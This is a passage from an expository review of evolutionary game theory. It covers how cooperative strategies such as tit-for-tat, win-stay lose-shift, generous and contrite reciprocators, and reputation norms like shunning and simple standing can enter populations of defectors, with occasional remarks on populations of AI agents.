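Both numbers follow from the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift earns b − c a round with its own kind. Against a defector it loses an average of c/2 a round, while the defector gains b/2. Its invasion barrier among defectors is therefore c/(b − c). Without tit-for-tat, the strategy that is easier to reach from the other is favoured in the long run. Under weak selection, this is win-stay, lose-shift if its barrier is below one half, which requires b to be more than 3c. With tit-for-tat available, defectors lose their dominance anyway, so win-stay, lose-shift only has to keep them out once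 it is established. It can do so when b − c is greater than b/2, which means b must be more than 2c.

Between those two thresholds, removing tit-for-tat makes the population defect in the long run instead of cooperating. Above 3, with weak selection, cooperation wins even without tit-for-tat. The population never settles on tit-for-tat in either range.

Imhof and colleagues also added a generous tit-for-tat to the four strategies and calculated the long-run shares for 10,000 players with c = 1:

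| Benefit b | No generous tit-for-tat | With q = 0.1 | With q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | always defect 97% | generous 63%, always defect 36% | always defect 95% |
| 2 | always defect 92% | generous 67%, always defect 30% | generous 49%, always defect 46% |
| 2.5 | win-stay, lose-shift 97% | win-stay, lose-shift 94% | win-stay, lose-shift 93% |

Tit-for-tat's share never reaches 2%. When benefits are low, strategies that forgive a little do well, but those that forgive more fail. At b = 1.5, the upper limit on generosity is 1/3, so a strategy with q = 1/3 has no protection against defectors.

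Baek and colleagues give a more direct counterexample to the idea that strict strategies must come first. They included all 16 strategies that respond to both players' last moves without randomizing. When cooperators give up little, a lone win-stay, lose-shift player is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. Once established, the strategy resists the other 15, and its long-run share is 26.0%, against 10.9% for always defect. When cooperators give up more, the shares are 7.8% and 26.6%. Tit-for-tat was also among the 16, so some populations will have reached cooperation through it, but win-stay, lose-shift could also replace defectors without it.

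These results apply to games in which both players move at once. Imhof and colleagues point out that win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects mistakes if players take turns. Purchasing and sales agents would probably take turns in many of their dealings.

### How a harmless newcomer lets in a harmful one

A strategy that can't invade a population on its own may be able to invade once another strategy has spread there. García and van Veelen (2018) call this an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat without mistakes. A defector does badly, but an unconditional cooperator does exactly as well as everyone else because they all cooperate in every round. The number of unconditional cooperators can therefore rise by chance, and once there are enough of them to exploit, defectors can spread.

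Drift can also help move a population from defection to cooperation. Among defectors, a suspicious player, which defects first and then copies its partner, behaves just like the rest, so its strategy can also become more common by drift. If a player then arrives that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner after that, the suspicious players copy its first move in round 2, and both sides cooperate from then on. Here, too, a strict strategy helps a more cooperative one succeed, but it spreads by drift and earns nothing extra until the cooperative one appears.

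García and van Veelen cite their earlier proof that every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly if the game is likely enough to continue and players may use any strategy. Giving strategies more memory or more complex rules doesn't prevent this. In their simulations, which put no limit on the complexity of strategies, indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the moves between equilibria in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They also warn that short runs can mislead. A well-known 1993 simulation reported cooperation emerging among defectors, but most of its runs lasted 200 generations, too few to show whether cooperation would later collapse.

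The proof concerns games without mistakes, where two strategies can behave identically forever. Mistakes reveal differences between them. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable among strategies of finite complexity when players sometimes err. Even then, a finite population with continuing mutation will eventually shift away from it by chance alone, though this may take an extremely long time.

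### When newcomers arrive often

Assuming that mutation is rare makes the mathematics manageable, but it may not be realistic. Experiments suggest that people try new strategies far more often than rare-mutation models allow, according to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023). Tkadlec and colleagues varied how often players pick a random reactive strategy instead of considering whether to copy someone. In a population of 100, cooperation was highest when players did this in 1% to 3% of updates, and it could be high even when the benefit of cooperation was less than twice the cost. When the benefit was that low, populations with much rarer mutation mostly defected.

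Frequent mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding reciprocators to a population of defectors, so enough of them may be present at once to pass their invasion barrier. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population. These defectors exploit unconditional cooperators more than reciprocators, which stops the population from drifting towards unconditional cooperation.

Tkadlec and colleagues tested this explanation with just three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and a generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1. The cost of cooperating was 70% of the benefit. The generous strategy needs about 26% of the population to spread among defectors, according to the barrier formula from the 1992 analysis, which is roughly what q = 1/3 needs in the running example. The population cooperated about 90% of the time when mutation occurred in about 2.5% to 6% of updates, but nearly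 everyone defected nearly all the time when it occurred in less than about 0.4%. Always cooperate was the weak point. When the researchers replaced it with a second copy of always defect, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

This shows that a steady flow of newcomers can carry a strategy over a barrier that a lone newcomer would seldom cross. It doesn't show that very forgiving players can manage alone, because a strategy with q = 0.1 is still fairly strict.

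In the full model, cooperation fell close to zero when the mutation rate was somewhat above the useful range, then rose to one half when every choice was random. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, also list the mutation rate among the conditions that can switch evolution between cooperation and defection.

It also matters which strategies arrive. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced the usual assumption that all mutations are equally likely with plausible alternatives and found less cooperation. Baek and colleagues found more cooperation when new strategies tended to have cooperation probabilities near 0 or 1. In their simulations, a strategy that cooperates only after being exploited survived even though always defect could easily displace it, because almost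 no random newcomer was close enough to always defect. A new version of a commercial AI agent probably resembles the previous version more than a random draw would, so the assumption that all new strategies are equally likely is doubtful for AI agents.

### How long the long run takes

Long-run shares don't show how long a population takes to reach them. In Baek and colleagues' four-strategy model, a third of the newcomers to a population of defectors play tit-for-tat and 1.3% of those take over, so it takes about 230 newcomers on average to replace the defectors. A strategy that takes over with little help from selection needs around 100 generations to do so in a population of 100. The model applies only if newcomers arrive further apart than that, so the average wait is more than 20,000 generations. Twenty thousand generations would take nearly 400 years if agents reviewed their strategies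 once a week, or two weeks if they did so every minute.

Barriers can make the wait far longer. Under the copying rule described earlier, with β as the intensity of selection, a lone newcomer's fixation probability in a population of N is

ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−β(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ))], summed over k from 1 to N − 1

where dᵢ is how much more the new strategy earns than the old one when i players use it. While the newcomers are below their barrier, the d terms are negative, and the exponential makes every further step count heavily against them. For 100 players, b = 3, c = 1 and very rare mistakes, the average number of attempts (1/ρ) is:

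| Takeover by a lone newcomer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift replaces always defect | 16 million | 270 |
| Tit-for-tat replaces always defect | 13 | 40 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift replaces tit-for-tat | 13 | 40 |
| Always defect replaces win-stay, lose-shift | 2.2 million | 220 |

With β = 1, players copy a role model who earns 1 more per round 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, they do so 52% of the time. Under the stronger selection, cooperation can emerge without a strict strategy, but this direct route takes an impractical 16 million attempts, while the route through tit-for-tat takes two steps of 13 attempts each. Under the weaker selection, the direct route is slower than the one through tit-for-tat but still usable. The direct route is also usable when cooperators give up little relative to the benefit they provide. With b = 10 and β = 1, win-stay, lose-shift replaces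 always defect directly in fewer than 500 attempts.

Tkadlec and colleagues prove that this split is general. In a large population of size N, each fixation probability is either exponentially small in N or at least roughly 1/N. Some takeovers therefore happen fairly readily, while others almost never happen.

Suppose the only two strategies are always defect and win-stay, lose-shift, with β = 1. In the long run, the population spends 88% of its time playing always defect and 12% playing win-stay, lose-shift, regardless of which came first. But if one newcomer a day tried the other strategy, a population that began with win-stay, lose-shift would keep it for about 6,000 years on average, and one that began with always defect would keep it for about 45,000 years. The first strategy would therefore decide the outcome over any period that people care about.

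Those waits depend on newcomers arriving one at a time. At these payoffs, the barrier for win-stay, lose-shift is about half the population, so a release that switched 60% of the agents to that strategy at once would clear it.

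## Other ways cooperation can start among defectors

In a randomly mixed population of defectors, generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 can't spread until it makes up about a quarter of the population, while tit-for-tat needs only about 1%. That comparison assumes players respond only to the last round and can't choose whom they meet or walk away. Researchers have built models that drop each of these assumptions. In some, a forgiving strategy can enter first, while in others the successful newcomer is a strict strategy in an unfamiliar form.

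### Clusters

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton gave the standard calculation in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). A small group of tit-for-tat players arrives among defectors, and its members have a fraction r of their matches with each other. The group is so small that an ordinary defector hardly ever meets it. With the tournament payoffs and matches of ten rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. The group therefore earns more than the defectors if

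30r + 9(1 − r) > 10

which means that r must exceed 1/21, or just under 5%.

The same reasoning can let in forgiving players. In the donation game with very long matches, the members of a small group average r(b − c) − (1 − r)cq a round and the defectors average almost nothing. The group spreads if r is greater than cq/(b − c + cq). For b = 3 and c = 1:

| q | Share of the population needed if meetings are random | Share of matches a small group needs within itself |
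|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 14% |
| 2/3 | no share is enough | 25% |
| 1 (always cooperate) | no share is enough | 33% |

Clustering lowers the requirement because most defectors never meet the group, so they gain nothing from its forgiveness. Unconditional cooperators, who never withhold help, can spread when r > c/b, which is Hamilton's 1964 rule for altruism between relatives. The group also keeps its advantage as it grows, provided its members still meet each other more often than chance by the same margin. If one developer's agents did 15% of their business with each other, a strategy with q = 1/3 could spread from a tiny share of the market.

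Networks produce clustering because players deal only with their neighbours. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculated how large b must be relative to c before players cooperate more than half the time, when selection is weak and new strategies are rare. On a network where b must be ten times c if players meet only once, endless repetition without mistakes lowers the requirement to 3.4 times for players whose response to the partner's last move is fixed. Any mistakes, however rare, raise it back to ten, because two tit-for-tat players then cooperate only half the time. Clusters of players with some randomness in their responses, such as generous tit-for-tat, are less vulnerable, because they lose the benefit of repetition gradually as mistakes become more common.

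### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant, after a determinant that equals zero in their proof. Some are extortionate, meaning the player always earns at least as much as its partner.

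The reactive strategy (0.6, 0) is an example of an extortioner when b = 3 and c = 1. If its partner cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6y. The extortioner earns 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y per round and the partner earns 1.8y − y = 0.8y, so the extortioner gets three times as much. The partner still does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 0.8 a round. Like tit-for-tat, an extortioner never cooperates after its partner defects, but it also sometimes defects after its partner cooperates.

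Its payoffs without mistakes show how it can help generous players to enter:

| Payoff to the row strategy | against always defect | against extortioner (0.6, 0) | against generous tit-for-tat (1, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | −0.33 | 0.44 | 2 |

An extortioner among defectors earns the same as they do, so extortion can become common by chance. A generous newcomer then earns 0.44 a round against extortioners, who earn nothing from each other. Generosity therefore spreads, even though each extortioner earns three times as much as the generous player in their match. Once generous players are common, they earn 2 a round from each other, while an extortioner among them earns only 1.33.

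Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found this sequence in simulations, then barred all new strategies that were close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, and cooperation hardly ever started in the larger populations. Extortion was nearly necessary in those populations, but each new strategy in these simulations differed only slightly from its parent. Small steps away from always defect give cooperation no advantage until the population has drifted to extortion. When Hilbe and colleagues let new strategies come from anywhere in the strategy space, cooperative strategies could enter directly, and populations became more cooperative overall.

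Stewart and Plotkin (2013) prove in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that, for any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with itself, some generous strategy has a better than neutral chance of replacing it if selection is weak and the population has more than two members. In the donation game, always defect is one such replaceable strategy. They also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players starting from extortion, with b = 3 and c = 1, and on average these moved to generosity.

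Like win-stay, lose-shift, a generous strategy replaces defectors directly much more easily under weak selection. By the fixation formula given earlier, a lone generous player with q = 1/3 replaces 100 defectors about once in 90 attempts when β = 0.1, slightly better than the one in 100 for a neutral mutant. When β = 1, it succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts, compared with once in 13 for tit-for-tat.

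Generous strategies can also resist newcomers if they aren't too generous. By Stewart and Plotkin's condition, resisting every possible newcomer in this game with 100 players requires a q of at most about 0.28. This is far below the limit of two thirds that keeps defection unprofitable, because the residents must also resist newcomers that exploit them while cooperating among themselves. Extortioners do well only in very small populations, where earning more than one's partner matters more. In larger populations, they mostly meet each other and earn nothing.

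### Staying out and leaving

If players may refuse to play and take a small safe payoff instead, abstainers can replace defectors without any reciprocity, because defectors who mostly meet each other earn less than players who stay out. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) describes how cooperators can then gain an advantage in a public goods game, in which a multiplier increases the group's contributions and all members share the result equally. When most players abstain, the remaining groups are small. In a group smaller than the multiplier, each contributor gets back more than it put in, so cooperators earn more than defectors.

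Two-player games can't shrink in this way. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) finds that when players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma only once, the only stable population is one in which everyone stays out. An exit option can help cooperation on a network, but a generous exit payoff makes everyone leave. According to *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, even when abstention lets cooperators in, the population usually cycles endlessly between cooperation, defection and abstention.

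Opting out is more useful in repeated games, because players can base the decision on what their partner did. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) reports that a small payoff for opting out is then enough for almost full cooperation. The payoff can't be too large, though. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, find that the option to end an association helps cooperation if the payoff for living alone is neither too large nor too small.

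Even with no payoff for living alone, cooperation can start if players can leave one partner for another. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) calls the rule of staying only if both players cooperated "Out-for-Tat". Suppose that players who follow this rule always cooperate, and that two of them stay together for 100 rounds on average before something separates them. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 200 from the partnership and loses 1 to every defector it meets while searching. Its total payoff stays positive even with almost 200 such meetings per partnership, so these players can spread from less than 1% of the population. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) isolated this mechanism from others that support cooperation and concluded that it is sufficient by itself.

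Leaving after a single defection is still strict, because the player never cooperates with that defector again. But defectors can leave too, and Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, point out that freedom to leave limits how well partners can discipline each other. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) describes how anonymity can lead to "serial defectors", who exploit one partner and move on to the next.

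### Relationships that start with a costly phase

Exploiting one partner after another stops being worthwhile if every new relationship starts with a period of defection. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study players who each follow a fixed sequence of moves. Whenever two partners' moves differ, both restart their sequences. Apart from always defect, every stable sequence opens with a "hazing period" of defection, and a player who exploits its partner later must go through that period again.

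Suppose that a group defects for h rounds and then cooperates for as long as the relationship lasts. A defector gets one round of cooperation out of each member and then triggers a restart, so it gains b once every h + 1 rounds. If players care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the group's barrier against always defect is

x* = c / [h(b − c)]

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 50% for one round of hazing, 25% for two rounds and 5% for ten. A generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/(h + 1) has exactly the same barrier, since both strategies cooperate with a constant defector in the same fraction of rounds. Hazing keeps the trade-off between strictness and generosity but moves the strictness to the opening, where it applies to every stranger, including those who would have cooperated.

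That loss can become large. Russell and colleagues found that more of the possible starting populations ended up at sequences with longer hazing than at the most efficient sequence, which cooperates as soon as it safely can. Efficient cooperation was a likely outcome only when the sequences were very short. Accidental restarts also put cooperating partners through the opening again. If restarts never happen by accident, the share of starting populations that end in universal defection shrinks to zero as the permitted sequences get longer, but this is no longer guaranteed when accidental restarts occur.

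### Contrite tit-for-tat

In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden proposed a different remedy for mistakes, in which each player is in good or bad standing. A player that cooperates is always in good standing afterwards. A player that defects falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was not. Sugden's strategy, contrite tit-for-tat, cooperates except when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. It therefore retaliates against an unprovoked defection, but after defecting by mistake, it accepts its partner's retaliation and keeps cooperating.

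This is what happens after the mistake that sent two tit-for-tat players into endless alternation:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | good | good |
| 2 | defects (mistake) | cooperates | bad | good |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | good | good |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | good | good |

When b = 3 and c = 1, each mistake lowers each player's total payoff by 2. With 1% noise, contrite players therefore average about 1.96 a round with each other, slightly more than generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3. Contrite players lose as little to defectors as tit-for-tat players do and gain about twice as much from each other, so their barrier is about 0.5% of the population, half of tit-for-tat's.

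Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, contrast this with generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, which they say need a "catalyser" to prepare a cooperative environment. They ran 100 simulations that began with always defect. The payoffs were Axelrod's, except that defecting on a cooperator earned 5.5 points instead of 5. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of moves, and random new strategies entered with a share of 0.11%. Contrite tit-for-tat or strategies very like it won 79 runs, and a harsher strategy that also uses standing, or its relatives, won the other 21. When defecting on a cooperator earned only 3.5 points, contrite strategies won 71 runs and relatives of win-stay, lose-shift won 20. The remaining nine ended with players alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

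These runs show that cooperation can start among defectors and last without a generous strategy taking over. They don't show that contrite players were the first to displace the defectors, because tit-for-tat was also available in every run. Turn-taking hinders win-stay, lose-shift but not contrite tit-for-tat. When Boerlijst and colleagues had players move alternately, every simulation settled on contrite tit-for-tat or a mixture of its relatives.

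Contrition fails when the players disagree about what happened. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B retaliates and considers itself justified. A saw no offence, so it treats B's defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. The two then alternate defections and average 1 a round, as tit-for-tat players do. After a long run of these, a transcript of recent rounds can't show who is in the wrong, because that depends on the first offence.

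Boerlijst and colleagues also describe "Prudent Pavlov", which corrects mistakes of both kinds. After any defection, it cooperates again only after two rounds of mutual defection. But it also cooperates with a constant defector in every third round, as a strategy with q = 1/3 does on average, so its barrier is again 25%. Prudent Pavlov therefore needs a large group to enter, whereas the previous strategy can enter in a small one but can't cope with misperception.

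### Agents that infer intentions

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that estimates the probability that its partner is its own type and values the partner's payoff in proportion to that probability. Its response to a defection depends on this estimate. In the donation game, it cooperates when the probability is above c/b, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the partner gains. The estimate starts at 50%, and the agent updates it after every move, taking into account that moves can go wrong and that the partner is making inferences too.

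This makes it strict with strangers and forgiving with established partners. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, partners may also be selfish or unconditionally altruistic, and players replace 2.5% of their intended moves with random ones. If a stranger defects in the first round, the estimate drops from 50% to between 2% and 3%, far below the third the agent requires to cooperate, so it stops. If the stranger cooperates first and defects in the second round, the two moves cancel out and the estimate returns to 50%, so the agent keeps cooperating. After ten rounds of cooperation, one defection barely changes the estimate.

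The agent also repairs an early mistake as a contrite player does. If one of two Bayesian Reciprocators defects by accident in the first round, the other does not cooperate in the second. The agent that defected infers that this is a reasonable response to its own defection, so it cooperates anyway. That raises the other's estimate back to 50%, and both cooperate from the third round on.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in populations of ten against purely selfish and purely altruistic players. The payoffs varied from one interaction to the next, with an average b of 5 and c of 1. With a 2.5% rate of random moves, Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, they outcompeted selfish players at error rates of up to almost 30%. These populations included no classic strict strategy,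 so the Bayesian Reciprocators did not need one to spread first. In a separate contest in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, they faced tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, extortioners and others. Adding the Bayesian Reciprocator made cooperation possible at higher error rates and in shorter games than with the other strategies alone.

These figures are long-run shares, and a single newcomer is already 10% of a population of ten, so they are little evidence of how easily the agent would enter a large population. The agent is also more sensitive to misperception than to wrong moves, because it assumes that both sides saw the same events. In a version where each pair met only once and players learned by watching others, cooperation survived when more than 20% of moves were wrong, but selfish players won when observers misread 7.5% of actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues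 call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it cares only about those it recognises as its own type. Agents from two developers could both be willing to cooperate but fail to recognise each other.

### Which entrants can do without strictness

Cooperation can start without a strict first stage when players cluster, since those who help everyone can replace defectors if they meet each other often enough. It can also start this way when players can abstain, but the resulting cooperation tends not to last. Under weak selection, a moderately forgiving newcomer can also take over by chance about as often as a neutral one.

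Extortioners, players who leave after one defection, and players who open every relationship by defecting use different methods from tit-for-tat, but they also withhold cooperation from defectors. The populations they enter still need a strategy that does this for cooperation to start.

Contrite tit-for-tat and the Bayesian Reciprocator are also strict with defectors, which helps them enter a population of defectors, but they repair mistakes among themselves from the beginning. A more forgiving strategy therefore doesn't have to replace them later, at least as long as partners agree about who defected first.

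## Strict and tolerant norms in populations that judge by reputation

Two agents that interact only once cannot later reward or retaliate against each other, but other agents who may have watched can. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Agents help those they judge good and refuse those they judge bad, so third parties reward helpers. Most models use a one-sided donation game, in which a donor either gives up c to give a recipient b or refuses, and observers then update their opinion of the donor.

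Observers update their opinions using a rule that researchers call a norm. Norms, like strategies, can be strict or tolerant, so the order in which they enter a population may also matter. One group of researchers tested this more systematically than for strategies by deleting the norms from a simulated population one at a time.

### Four judgements make sixteen norms

A simple norm takes two facts into account: whether the donor helped, and whether the observer thought the recipient good or bad. That gives four cases. A norm labels the donor good or bad in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible norms. Four of them dominate the literature:

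| Norm | Helped a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a good recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good |

Shunning and simple standing differ only when the recipient is bad. The donor then loses its good reputation under shunning and keeps it under simple standing, whether or not it helps. The 16 norms also include the two unconditional strategies, because an agent that labels everyone bad never helps and one that labels everyone good always helps.

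"Strict" has a slightly different meaning here. Agents using a strict norm judge others bad more readily than agents using a tolerant one. All four of these norms involve enforcement, because agents using any of them withhold help from those they judge bad.

Bad reputations can spread under a strict norm even if defectors are rare. Suppose 1% of agents always defect, everyone else uses shunning, and all observers agree. A shunner keeps its good reputation in a round only if its recipient has one too. The share of shunners with a good reputation therefore shrinks by about 1% a round, falling to half after 70 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. Image scoring has the same weakness when everyone uses it, because a donor that refuses a defector loses its good reputation. Under stern judging or simple standing, donors can refuse defectors safely, so only the defectors end up with a bad reputation.

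### From shunning to simple standing

Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017), in *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, put all 16 norms into one population of 500 agents. Each agent started with a random norm and kept its own list of opinions about the others. A generation lasted 500 rounds, and in each round every agent acted once as a donor to a random recipient, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each generation began with all opinions reset to good.

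Between generations, every agent formed a new norm by combining the norms of two parent agents. High earners were much more likely to be chosen as parents. The agent copied each of the four judgements from one parent or the other at random, and each judgement then had a 1% chance of flipping. Yamamoto and colleagues ran this process 50 times without errors and 50 times with errors in 0.1% of actions and 0.1% of judgements. Each run lasted 1,000 generations.

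Without errors, most runs followed the same sequence. At first, defectors and shunners coexisted, and almost nobody helped. Once shunners had driven out the defectors, stern judging spread and cooperation rose abruptly. Simple standing then replaced stern judging, and agents that label everyone good also became common. The population settled into a mixture of four norms under which all help counts as good, even help for bad recipients. With errors, the sequence was less distinct, and populations went through stern judging less often and image scoring more often.

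This resembles the move from tit-for-tat to generous strategies in direct reciprocity. Populations that began with only defectors took similar paths because mutation introduced the missing norms.

The regularity may come partly from how the model creates norms. Each step in the error-free sequence changes one judgement from bad to good. An agent that labels everyone bad becomes a shunner if it starts to approve of helping good recipients. A shunner that also approves of refusing to help bad recipients becomes a stern judge, and a stern judge that also approves of helping bad recipients follows simple standing. Mutation usually flips one judgement at a time, so it produces single steps like these most easily.

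### Deleting one norm at a time

To test whether cooperation needed the strict norms, Yamamoto and colleagues adapted the gene knockout, in which geneticists disable a gene to see what goes wrong. They banned one norm for a whole run. Whenever an agent would have adopted it, the program assigned one of the other 15 at random. They called a norm indispensable if average cooperation without it was below 10% after 1,000 generations.

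Shunning and image scoring were indispensable with or without errors. Without shunning, no other norm could displace the defectors. Without image scoring, shunners survived but never grew beyond a small minority. With errors, simple standing was indispensable too. Deleting stern judging did less damage. In the model without errors, cooperation then reached only about 30% even when b was large, but with errors it could still evolve if b was large enough.

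Image scoring was seldom the most common norm, so it would have been easy to overlook. Yamamoto and colleagues call image scoring and shunning "unsung hero norms" because cooperation depends on them, but they are in the minority once it is established.

In a follow-up, Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation*, asked whether a population still needs these norms once it cooperates. They let all 16 compete for 1,000 generations, by which time all 50 runs had reached stable cooperation. Then they deleted one norm and continued for another 1,000 generations. Only the loss of simple standing ended cooperation. The results of the two studies fit together like this:

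| Norm deleted | From the start, no errors | From the start, with errors | After cooperation is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | no cooperation | no cooperation | cooperation survives |
| Image scoring | no cooperation | no cooperation | cooperation survives |
| Stern judging | about 30% at most | cooperation if b is large enough | cooperation survives |
| Simple standing | cooperation only if b is large enough | no cooperation | cooperation collapses |

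The 2022 paper calls shunning, image scoring and simple standing *pioneer norms*, after the plants that first colonise bare lava and prepare it for others. It also calls simple standing the only *keystone norm*, after species such as sea otters, whose removal can make an ecosystem collapse.

None of the norms that coexisted with simple standing could replace it, because each had a flaw. Agents that label everyone good help defectors. Another surviving norm treats refusing to help good recipients as good, so it does not discourage defection. Image scoring penalizes agents for refusing to help defectors and works poorly when errors occur.

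### What the deletions prove

The deletion runs are direct evidence that shunning is necessary for cooperation in this model. Cooperation failed when shunning was unavailable, even though the rules and the other norms stayed the same.

But strictness alone never produced cooperation in these runs. In the runs with errors and no simple standing, shunners outcompeted defectors but then refused to help each other. The strict norm could therefore appear to be succeeding in the first half of such a run. The population needed shunning to remove the defectors and a more tolerant norm for the remaining agents to help each other.

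The strict norms had to be able to appear during a run, but they did not have to be present at the start. The 2022 paper warns that a cooperative society may discard shunning and image scoring as useless and then be unable to recover if it falls back into defection. This warning is based on runs in which those norms were missing from the start, not on an experiment in which cooperation collapsed and had to be rebuilt. In an ordinary run, mutation would bring the discarded norms back. Shunning differs by one judgement from the norm that labels everyone bad, so mutation keeps producing shunners in a population of defectors.

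The late deletions also show that whether a population needs a particular strategy depends on its starting mix. A population that already contains plenty of agents using simple standing doesn't need shunners, much as a large enough group of generous tit-for-tat players doesn't need tit-for-tat.

Agents barred from a norm get a random one instead, so each deletion also keeps adding agents with random norms. There may be many of them if the deleted norm was common, and they might account for some of the loss of cooperation. For simple standing, this is probably not the main explanation, because deleting any of the three norms that coexisted with simple standing also added such agents, and cooperation survived. The early deletions have no equally good control. Yamamoto and colleagues also deleted only single norms, which can miss cases where two norms substitute for each other.

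### Copying a norm whole or in parts

Whether the strict norm later gives way depends on how agents learn. *A Theoretical Approach to Norm Ecosystems* (Uchida, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) compared two learning rules for the same 16 norms in an infinite population without errors, with b = 7 and c = 1. Under one rule, agents copied a successful agent's whole norm. Under the other, they assembled a norm from the judgements of two parents, as in the deletion studies.

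Typical cooperative runs began the same way whether agents copied whole norms or one judgement at a time. Defectors and shunners spread, then stern judging rose and cooperation rose with it. Stern judging remained the most common norm from then on if agents copied whole norms, but it died out if they copied one judgement at a time. In that case, the more tolerant a norm was, the more common it became.

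Uchida and colleagues swapped the unit of copying between the two rules to check that it was responsible for the difference. Stern judging survived when agents inherited a whole norm from a single parent, but not when they imitated separate judgements from several other agents. So the early strict stage appeared under both rules, but the final move to tolerance depended on whether agents could mix parts of different norms. A developer that replaces one AI model with another is closer to copying a whole norm, while one that adjusts a single instruction is closer to copying part of a norm.

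Uchida and colleagues also found that some starting mixes never reached cooperation under either rule. This is history dependence, but they describe only the successful runs and don't report how often runs failed.

### Letting agents choose how to act

In the deletion studies, every agent followed the same action rule of helping those it judged good and refusing the rest, so agents could differ only in how they judged. This excludes, for example, an agent that judges others accurately but exploits them anyway, or one whose behaviour depends on its own reputation.

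In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) removed this restriction. They simulated all 2,080 distinct combinations of an action rule and a norm that can also take the donor's own reputation into account. Judgements were private and subject to error, and new strategies arrived one at a time in populations of 50. With so many possible invaders, cooperation was hard to maintain when everyone mixed freely, but it evolved reliably when the population was divided into groups.

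Murase and Hilbe's results confirm that simple standing rarely takes hold among defectors. When the only other strategies were always cooperate and always defect, agents using simple standing cooperated well among themselves, but a single agent using it had almost no chance of taking over a population of defectors. Earlier work had proved the strategy evolutionarily stable, which means only that it resists rare newcomers once it is common. Murase and Hilbe did not test the model without shunning, so their results don't show that shunning must come first.

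The most successful strategy in these groups was a compromise. Agents using it approve of all help and disapprove of refusals, except when a good agent refuses a bad one. A bad agent therefore can't regain a good reputation by refusing other bad agents and has to help someone.

A strict stage can also appear when the norm is fixed and only the action rules compete. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, gave agents three possible reputations: good, neutral and bad. Helping raises a donor's reputation by one level and refusing lowers it by one, unless the recipient is bad, in which case refusing changes nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the population went through four stages:

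1. Unconditional defectors took over.
2. Agents that help only neutral recipients replaced them, and cooperation rose to about a third.
3. Agents that help only good recipients briefly became the majority.
4. Agents that help good and neutral recipients replaced those, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%.

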